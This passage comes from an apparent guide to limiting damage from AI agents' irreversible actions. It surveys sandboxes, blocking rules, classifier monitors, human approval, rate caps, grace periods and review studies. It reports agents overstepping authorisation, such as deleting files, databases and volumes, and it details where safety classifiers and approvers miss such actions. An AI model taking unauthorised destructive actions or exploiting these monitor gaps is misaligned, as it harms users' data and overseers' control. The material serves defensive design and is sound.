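Zhai, Li and Wang infer from the ratio ρ that, of *n* actions, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* on average will be difficult or impossible to reverse. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but real agents seem to use some tools far more than others. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of almost a million tool calls appeared irreversible, compared with 21.5% of the tools in the registry.

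The two figures are compatible because one is a share of tools and the other is a share of calls. If an agent has ten tools, two of them irreversible, and only eight of its 1,000 calls go to those two, then 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its calls are. The sources also classify actions differently. The registry labels a tool by its broadest effect, whereas Anthropic had its model Claude judge individual calls in context. Nearly half of those calls were for software engineering, where agents repeatedly edit the same files, so a customer-service agent could easily have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

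A designer needs the count of tools to know how many require a preventive control, and the count of calls to know how often those controls will interrupt someone. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call in 100 calls, assuming such calls are spread evenly and independently.

### Six actions of a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop gives an agent six tools. The classes below follow Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, but the judgements about the shop are illustrative.

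| Action | Class | What could change the class | Prevention needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | R0 | – | No |
| Edit a draft reply | R1 | R4 if the system saves no earlier version | No, if someone has tested restoring it |
| Issue a refund | R2 while the shop can cancel it | R3 once the customer has the money | Yes, above a set budget |
| Email a customer | R4 | – | Yes |
| Change access rights | R3 | R4 if anyone uses the access to see private data | Yes |
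| Delete an account | R4 | R1 if the agent can restore it in full; R3 if only an administrator can | Yes, unless the agent can restore it |

Reading an order needs no approval in itself, but it makes later actions riskier because the agent could then put the order's data into an email or a web address. This risk is the reason to track what an agent has read.

Refunds are the hardest action to classify. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades twelve kinds of action, lists moving funds as irreversible, which is sensible for a bank's wire transfer. But a shop can cancel a refund that is still pending, and may be willing to write off a wrong refund of $20 once it has gone through. A budget should cap the total as well as each payment, because an agent that repeats a $20 mistake 5,000 times will cost the shop $100,000 without exceeding the per-payment limit.

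The same source calls permission changes irreversible, but the definition of R3 allows for recovery. Either way, someone should approve the change first.

Deleting an account is the easiest action for the shop to redesign. If "delete" only hides the account for 30 days, and the agent can bring all of it back during that time, a wrong deletion becomes restorable. The shop can then rely on containment, as long as it notices the error within those 30 days. It should first test this on a dummy account and check that deletion doesn't also send the customer a farewell email or cancel an order already on its way.

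## Choosing preventive controls and measuring what they miss

Four of the shop agent's six actions need a preventive control, and the shop has to choose which kind. An action can go through up to five kinds in this order: permissions on the agent's account, an isolated workspace, fixed blocking rules, an automatic classifier, and a person who approves or refuses it. Whatever gets past these controls has to be contained, so anyone designing the containment needs to know how much that is.

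In tests, agents overstep fairly often. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, that tempted them to take "overeager" steps, meaning steps the user had not authorised. In three products that let the agent act without asking, 5.4% to 27.7% of runs included at least one overeager step, depending on the product and the model. *SNARE* (2026), a similar benchmark, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of its harmless tasks. Researchers built both sets of tasks to provoke the error, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

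### Narrow permissions

The first control is an account with only the permissions the agent's task requires. The database or payment service then rejects any other request. If the shop's agent has no right to change access settings, it can't change them by mistake, and nobody has to estimate a miss rate for that error. The OWASP Foundation, which publishes software security guidance, calls this principle "least agency". *Parallax* explains it to mean that an agent should earn its autonomy within limits instead of getting it by default.

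Someone has to find out what each task requires before limiting the agent's permissions to it. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent gets stuck and someone has to widen them, which tempts people to grant broad access from the start.

Permissions also can't stop an agent from using a permitted tool wrongly, such as by issuing a refund to the wrong customer. To catch such errors, *Parallax* separates the software that decides from the software that acts and puts an independent checker between them. In a test run by the system's own designer, it blocked 98.9% of 280 cases. These were all deliberate attacks, so the test doesn't measure how often the system misses honest mistakes.

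### An isolated workspace

A sandbox is an isolated workspace that limits which files an agent's commands can reach and often blocks network access, so a mistake inside it can damage only what is inside. Much of a coding agent's work fits within these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval to go beyond it.

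Sandboxes take effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that a badly fitting sandbox contributed to 41. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. Even with the sandbox on, the agent could delete any project file it could write to. Only two of the six coding agents compared in the study have a sandbox on by default.

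A sandbox is much less useful to the shop. To issue a real refund, the agent needs a connection to the payment service, and once it has one, the sandbox no longer protects the customer's money.

### Fixed blocking rules

A fixed rule compares an action with a pattern and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The pattern might name a tool, a folder, a web domain or an amount of money. Rules take almost no computation, produce the same result for the same action, and can be read by anyone. They work best for errors that a designer can describe exactly in advance. The shop can use a rule to cap refunds without anyone judging individual cases.

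Rules are far less reliable for free-form commands because a command's text often doesn't reveal its effect. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in 52 of their 290 reports, although three of the six products come with at least 120 default rules.

Many restrictions that people want can't be expressed as permission patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers had written in plain language for Claude Code, and estimates with a classifier that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them. A check against human annotators showed that this estimate was too high. For example, permission patterns can't enforce a rule against saving passwords in shared code, because they don't inspect what a file contains.

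A rule that the software can't enforce is only an instruction to the model. In 56 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction, sometimes because a long session had pushed the instruction out of the text it was working from. Instructions do help. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code with one model on 76 paired scenarios. It overstepped its authorised scope in 17.1% of them when the request didn't state that scope, and in none when it did. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a broader set of scenarios that also varied other features.

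Another option is to write rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and have a model work out which tools have which consequences. Yan (2026) built such a system in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. On 100 new tools, many of them chosen to be ambiguous, its labels for what a tool can do exactly matched human annotators' labels in 69% of cases. A wrong label can make the system apply the wrong rule every time the tool is used afterward.

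### An automatic classifier

A classifier is a model that judges each action in context before it takes effect. In March 2026 Anthropic published the design and first results of a classifier for Claude Code's auto mode. Read-only actions skip the check. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because developers can review those in the version history. This leaves errors in project files to containment, which is reasonable if somebody can restore the files and no live system depends on them in the meantime.

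For everything else, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, the classifier works in two stages:

1. A fast filter gives a one-word answer, block or allow, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the model gets the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't sway the decision. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

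Anthropic tested this on real actions by its own employees' agents and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the rate of false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but more than doubles the misses, a tradeoff Anthropic chose to accept. Each false block makes the agent retry. With the second stage, a session of 100 checked calls would usually have no false blocks, instead of eight or nine.

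The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about nine misses among 52 actions. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for a measured share *p* of *n* cases is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 9/52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The classifier may therefore miss one overeager action in eleven, or nearly one in three.

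The 52 actions probably aren't a fair sample, so even this range may be unreliable. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage and choose the classifier's inputs, so the system probably does somewhat better on them than it would on new ones.

### Why the classifier misreads consent

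In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

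Other evidence suggests that consent is generally hard to judge. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether automatic checks give the right answer when the operation stays the same and only the authorisation differs. Each of its 40 scenarios has four versions, and a check passes a scenario only if it handles all four correctly. Depending on the method, checks passed between 0 and 34 scenarios. Because the scenarios were written for the test, these figures show how much the method matters but don't predict failure rates in use.

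Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Anthropic's classifier under much harder conditions. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs. Many of the requests were vague about which items the user meant, and the items the agent was allowed to change were next to very similar ones that it wasn't. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unauthorised. Of these, 115 went through, a miss rate of 81.0%, while 19.8% of the authorised changes were wrongly blocked.

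The exemption for project files explains some of the missed changes, since 93 of the 253 changes never reached the classifier. Among the 160 it evaluated, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. It was stricter when a request concerned important systems, but that mostly produced more false blocks. False blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8% of authorised changes, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

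Ji and colleagues don't claim that their result contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Their tasks were simulated, they ran each request once with one model, and they deliberately chose cases near the boundary of what the user had authorised. The study is best read as a warning about vague requests. A shop that tells its agent to "sort out the old accounts" should expect a classifier to miss far more than its published rate suggests.

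OpenAI uses a similar reviewer for actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it replaces the person who would otherwise decide and doesn't widen what the agent may do. In the breakdown of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and missed the other 9.7%. They warn that it doesn't guarantee security and never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

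Anthropic has strengthened its classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it. After the changes, its miss rate on artificial attacks supplied by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. But an attack is a different problem from a vague request by an honest user, so this result doesn't show how the newer version would do on the maintenance tasks.

### A human's approval

The last preventive control is a prompt that shows a person the proposed action and waits for approval. The person may know things that the rules and classifiers don't account for, for example that the "old" account belongs to the shop's biggest customer. Approval also leaves a record of who allowed what, which *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a guide to software delivery, lists as a benefit of manual approval. The drawbacks it lists are that work stops until someone responds and that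 deadline pressure can turn the approval into a formality.

Products that ask first seem to overstep less. In Qu and colleagues' tests, agents in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The products differ in other ways, and the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

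Whether permission prompts prevent harm depends on how well people answer them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported the largest test of this so far. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

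The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two controls would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but at their overall rate they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed apparently looked harmless to people too. A designer who multiplies the two miss rates, as if the controls failed independently, will therefore overestimate how much protection they provide together.

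Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the drop may also occur because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

### How far the August study can be trusted

With 1,053 testers, chance can't explain a gap between 13.6% and 89%, but there are other reasons to be cautious about what these figures represent. Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and used the result to justify changing its default setting. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. People protecting their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%, though it is unclear by how much.

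The test may also have been easy for the classifier, because it used commands planted at random, which the user did not seem to have agreed to. The dangerous actions that the classifier misses are typically ones the user does seem to have agreed to. Its 11% miss rate in the test is therefore not a good estimate of how often it would miss an overeager action.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under the classifier.

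Unlike the planted commands, this evidence comes from real work, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, the share of all sessions with serious harm would be 0.063% under manual approval and 0.072% under the classifier, reversing the ranking found among flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

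The developer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of the commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which means relying on narrow permissions and isolation.

Yan's experiment provides some independent evidence, which is less favourable to automatic review. In it, 113 participants with no software background each supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence. Yan's reported totals and differences imply that the first group blocked roughly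 60% of the excessive actions, the model 54% and the third group 40%.

People approving individual actions did far better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because they saw only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them, so refusing never became unusual. It may also have helped that the prompts described each action in ordinary language. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

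The standing rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not clearly save participants time once Yan included setup time.

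### How friction defeats prevention

Every prompt and false block gives users a reason to remove the control. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that they approve automatically, since most prompts concern harmless commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything, though they often reject a plan because they prefer another one rather than because it is dangerous. The planted commands are better evidence that many approvals are automatic.

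Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything, and auto mode ignores those. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizable minority of Codex users.

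This puts a ceiling on what approval can achieve. If a share *b* of sessions run without checks, and approvers miss a share *m* of harmful actions in the rest, the overall miss rate is

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*

assuming that harmful actions are spread evenly over sessions. With *b* at 25%, even perfect approvers would leave a miss rate of 25%. With the testers' miss rate of 86.4%, it would be about 90%. Some of the unchecked sessions presumably run in sandboxes where little can go wrong, so the real figure may be lower. Still, a stricter control that many people switch off can easily prevent less than a looser one they keep.

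According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic had made its classifier-based auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, while scripted use still started with manual approval.

### Deciding what a person should approve

Anthropic nevertheless advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it had written that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. Both statements fit the August results if people review requests only occasionally and do so deliberately. Someone who sees three important requests a day can give each one more attention than someone who has just clicked through 50 trivial ones.

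For the shop, that would mean removing any permission the agent doesn't need, capping refunds with a fixed rule, and letting a classifier check routine emails. Only permanent deletions, unusually large refunds and changes to access rights would need a person's approval. The approval prompt should state the consequence in plain words and show the steps that led to it. An approver who sees each step alone can miss a harm that arises only from several steps together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links earlier actions to their combined effect to address this.

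The published miss rates won't be right for the shop's own staff and tasks, but the shop can measure its own rate by copying the August method and occasionally planting a harmless request that looks dangerous. If staff approve 10 of 100 such requests, the 95% Wilson interval for their miss rate is about 6% to 17%. The shop would have to spread the planted requests over months, because too many at once would tire the approvers or teach them to expect a test.

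## Limiting how long and how far an unnoticed error can run

Some harmful actions will get past the shop's rules, classifier and staff, and nobody will notice them straight away. The shop can limit the damage by restricting in advance how long an error can continue, how much it can change and how many customers it can affect. These limits don't depend on anyone recognising the error, so they also work against mistakes nobody foresaw. The table lists seven measures, with illustrative settings for the shop.

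| Measure | What it limits | Possible setting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review at fixed intervals | Time | Every two hours | Staff time |
| Cap per hour | Quantity | 100 record changes | Blocked work at busy times |
| Automatic stop | Quantity | $1,000 of refunds in a day | False alarms that halt everything |
| Grace period | Time before an action becomes final | 30 days for deleted accounts, 15 minutes for emails | Storage, slower replies |
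| Work on a copy, merged later | Reach | Bulk edits go live after a check | Delay, conflicting changes |
| Expiring credential | Time | One hour | Interrupted tasks |
| Staged release | Reach | 5% of customers first | Weeks of waiting |

### The most damage possible between two reviews

Suppose the agent can change at most *r* records an hour and a member of staff reviews its changes every *T* hours. If that person catches the error at the next review, then

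wrong changes ≤ *r* × *T*

If the agent is capped at 100 changes an hour and reviewed every two hours, it can get at most 200 records wrong between reviews. An error that begins at a random moment runs for half the interval on average, so the expected number of wrong records is at most 100. If staff could correct no more than 50 records by hand, the shop would need to review every half hour or lower the cap.

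The real maximum can be higher. If the agent keeps working during a review that takes 30 minutes, the maximum rises from 200 to 250. If each review has a 50% chance of catching the error, the error lasts two intervals on average and the expected damage can reach 400. Companies seem to publish very little about how long their after-the-fact checks take, so a designer will have to measure that delay.

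The number of changes an agent can make between reviews also depends on how the software counts an hour. If a cap of 100 changes an hour resets on the hour, the agent can make 100 changes at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00, and up to 300 between reviews at 10:30 and 12:30. If the cap applies to every 60-minute period, the maximum between those reviews is 200.

### Why a review interval needs a cap

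The agent that reportedly deleted 48,218 files at about 470 a second could have deleted 3.4 million between reviews held every two hours. With a cap of 100 deletions an hour, it would have taken 20 days to delete the 48,218 files, and the first review would have found at most 200 missing.

The cap has to limit the harm done as well as the number of calls. The command that Abdelwahab reproduces from the PocketOS incident is a single request to delete a volume, so even a limit of one call an hour would have allowed it. The shop should count the records, dollars or messages that each call affects, and reject any call that exceeds the limit. It should also apply the cap to all its agents together, because ten agents that are each allowed 100 changes an hour can make 1,000 in total.

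A sensible starting cap is slightly above the number of refunds in the busiest normal hour in the shop's records. This will still block legitimate refunds on unusual days. If a product recall brings in 400 valid refund requests and the cap is 50 refunds an hour, the last customers wait eight hours. A person, but not the agent, should therefore be able to raise the cap.

### Automatic stops and the Knight Capital loss

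A cap slows down an agent that is making mistakes, while an automatic stop halts it until a person restarts it. If the stop triggers at a total of *Q* and takes *d* hours to work, then

damage ≤ *Q* + *r* × *d*

This limit holds even if nobody reviews anything, but a slow counter weakens it. If the counter updated only once a minute, the file-deleting agent could exceed its threshold by about 28,000 files.

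On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it had no such stop on the software that sent its orders to the market. The software was not an AI agent, but it acted on a live system much faster than people could respond. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US securities regulator settled the case, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. (Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.)

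That server still held an old function that split large orders into smaller ones. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter the function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the function on. When 212 customer orders arrived with that setting, the server kept sending smaller orders regardless of how many had already gone through. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades.

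Senior staff noticed something was wrong when they saw large holdings and short sales building up at the market open. But their monitoring tool raised no alerts, didn't display the limits that applied, and became inaccurate under heavy volume. The account collecting the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, Knight's unwanted holdings and short sales added up to about $6.65 billion. If that total had grown evenly, it would have passed $2 million in about a second. The real growth was surely uneven, but a stop linked to the limit would very probably have prevented almost all of the loss.

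The engineers looked for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well. An automatic stop doesn't require anyone to understand the fault first. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it evidently knew how to build them.

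The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the software with the orders entering it. A shop could likewise stop its agent if the agent issues more refunds than customers have requested. This check can catch an error well before the total looks unusual, and it doesn't block a genuine rush of requests.

Stopping the agent can also cause problems. A false alarm halts every task, including the harmless ones, and a stop at the wrong moment may leave a customer with a cancelled order and no refund. The shop should set the threshold at a loss it can absorb, and let the agent finish or cancel any small step it has already started.

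### Grace periods for deletions and messages

Hiding the shop's deleted accounts for 30 days before permanently erasing them creates a grace period in which someone can cancel the deletion.

Railway, the host in the PocketOS case, changed its deletion rules afterwards. Volumes deleted through its web dashboard already had a 48-hour grace period, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. Abdelwahab states that all deletions now have the 48-hour period and that Railway also delays the deletion of backups. A forum reply in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, apparently from Railway's staff, confirms the 48-hour period. Tom's Hardware also reports the change, but relies on Railway's blog post. This is good evidence that the rules changed, but it all comes from the company, and an independent test would be stronger.

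Abdelwahab also says the problem can't happen again, which is too confident. In *Database lost*, pig113-collab asked Railway's forum for help and was told that nobody can recover a volume after 48 hours, or at all if someone has force-deleted it. An agent with permission to force-delete a volume could skip the 48-hour grace period.

Two days may also be too short. If an agent deletes something at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Railway emails administrators a link that cancels the deletion, according to a support bot's answer in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. That email also alerts them to the deletion, if one of them reads it over the weekend.

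Other companies allow longer. According to *Undelete a database*, InfluxData gives customers of one of its database products about seven days to restore a deleted database and lets customers of another product choose the period. Under a 2026 change described in *Snowpark Container Services job service*, Snowflake copies a storage volume before deleting it and keeps the copy for seven days by default. To set the recovery period, a designer should start with the longest time an error is likely to go unnoticed and add the time needed to reach someone who can restore the data.

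Keeping deleted data has drawbacks. Snowflake bills customers for the copies. An anonymous Railway user complained in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that a deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit and blocked a new installation. InfluxData can't restore a database if a new one has taken its name, so an agent that tried to repair its mistake by creating an empty database with the old name would interfere with the recovery.

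Outgoing emails can have a grace period too, but nothing draws attention to a wrong email waiting in a queue. A 15-minute delay helps only if a person or a program checks the queue in that time. The delay also makes every customer wait longer for a reply.

### Working on a copy and merging later

*Remediation*, by Vanlightly, recounts how a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and moved each file to a place that didn't exist, which deleted the files one by one. The story comes from a post that its author has since removed. If the agent had been working on a copy, the user would have lost only the copy, and comparing it with the original would have shown that every file was missing.

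Railway offers something similar for changes to a customer's servers and databases. The dashboard collects the changes, shows how they differ from the current setup, and applies them only after the user confirms. The PocketOS agent bypassed this step by sending its request directly to Railway's software interface. A copy limits an agent's reach only if the agent lacks permission to change the original.

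The protection also ends when staff merge the agent's changes into the live records. If they merge 5,000 changes in one step, they release all the errors among them at once, regardless of the hourly cap. The shop should limit each merge to as many changes as someone can realistically examine. Frequent merges also reduce conflicts, because colleagues keep editing the live records while the agent works on its copy.

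### Expiring credentials

A credential, such as a password or an access token, lets an agent use another system. If it expires after an hour, it stops working even if everyone has forgotten that it exists. At PocketOS, the agent found a long-lived token in a file on the user's computer, and the token gave access to the whole account. An expiry date would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it, because the deletion took nine seconds, which is shorter than any practical token lifetime.

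Expiry is therefore mainly useful against access that nobody remembered to remove and errors that continue slowly for days. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens, but doesn't give their lifetime. A reasonable lifetime is slightly longer than the task usually takes, since a token that expires halfway through can leave work unfinished. Expiry only limits the agent if it can't renew its own token without someone's approval.

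The system that receives the request has to enforce the expiry of the sender's authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a worker program that has lost its authority to make changes but has not detected the loss. The program keeps trying to make changes, and only a check at the system it is trying to change can stop it.

### Releasing to a small share of users first

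In a staged release, a small share of customers gets a new version of the agent, or an agent with a new permission, before everyone else. If the first stage covers 5% of customers, an error during that stage can directly affect at most that 5%, provided the agent can't change anyone else's records.

The size of the first stage determines how long it has to last. If an error occurs in a share *p* of requests, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* requests is

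1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An error that happens once in 1,000 requests has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in about 3,000 requests. If the shop receives 1,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, the new version takes 60 days to handle that many. At 20% it takes 15 days but exposes four times as many customers each day. Someone also has to notice the error when it occurs.

Each stage of a rollout gives useful evidence only about what the agent does during that stage. Knight began installing its new code on a few servers at a time on 27 July, five days before the loss. But the trading programme that needed the code didn't start until 1 August, so the earlier stages probably had no orders that could reveal that a server was missing the code. For similar reasons, Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority separately for each class of action. Months of good draft replies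 would not show that an agent is ready to issue refunds without approval.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can override or reverse their output and bring them to a safe halt, for example with a stop button (European Commission, *Article 14*). After a postponement in July 2026, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The listed fields include employment, education and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Providers of high-risk systems must also report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two for a widespread infringement or a serious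 disruption of critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 73*). Lawmakers did not postpone Article 73, but they did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*), so these deadlines probably have little effect before December 2027. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, organisations must already notify the authority of a personal-data breach, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of it where feasible. A proposal to allow 96 hours was still in committee in July 2026 (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*).

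All these reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of the incident, so they don't limit how long an error can continue unnoticed. A company could overlook a data exposure for six months, report it the day after finding it, and still meet the deadline. The US rule that Knight broke does limit the damage, because it requires brokers to have controls that block orders above a preset financial threshold.

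## Noticing an error after the agent has acted

Several of the shop's limits, such as the grace period for deleted accounts and the two-hourly review, work only if someone notices the error in time. People are more likely to notice a visible failure, which produces a signal such as an error message or a failed test, than a silent failure, after which everything still appears to work.

### How often people caught silent defects

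Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers measured approval before an action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find errors in work that an agent has already done. The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could then read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run a set of ready-made checks.

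Each participant had two tasks of each of these kinds:

- The code was correct and passed the checks.
- The code had a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect.
- The code had a visible failure. The checks failed, and a comment explained the problem.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. They were nearly always confident, whether or not they had found the defect. On silent-defect tasks, their average confidence that the finished code met every requirement was 4.13 out of 5, and they rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. In the first round of tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. A manager who asks reviewers how sure they are will therefore learn very little about whether they missed something.

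Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants readily identified the visible failures, but they don't report a detection rate for these failures or an average confidence for either of the other two conditions. The detection rate would mean little, because participants had to get the checks to pass before they could hand in their work.

Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, so the 39% is not a general rate for silent errors either.

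### Why most checks could not have exposed the defect

The instructions warned participants that the ready-made checks covered only basic functions. In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed defects, they had done more than run those checks, so most of the failures happened later in the process.

| Stage reached | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
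| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages.)

In 23 cases the extra checking was generic. Participants reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. The billing task shows why this often can't work. The program had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the defective code ignored refunds. An example without a refund gives the right total either way, and so does a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund exposes the defect, because the code returns the full charge instead of zero.

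A check can reveal an error only if the error would change the check's result. At the shop, a reviewer might open ten refunds and confirm that each has an order number, a date and an amount. A refund to the wrong customer has all three, so to find it the reviewer has to compare the refund with the customer's request.

In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't understand what it meant. In four others, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

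### What went with better detection

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so reviewing more slowly doesn't necessarily catch more defects. Participants who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Clicks and keystrokes would therefore be a poor measure of a reviewer's diligence.

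Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Feedback may help. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. Practice or suspicion could explain some of the improvement, since one participant concluded that the tasks contained traps.

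A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involve six people, so this is weak evidence at most. If the effect is real, people supervising a reliable agent would be less likely to catch its silent defects, because they would nearly always be reviewing after a run of correct work.

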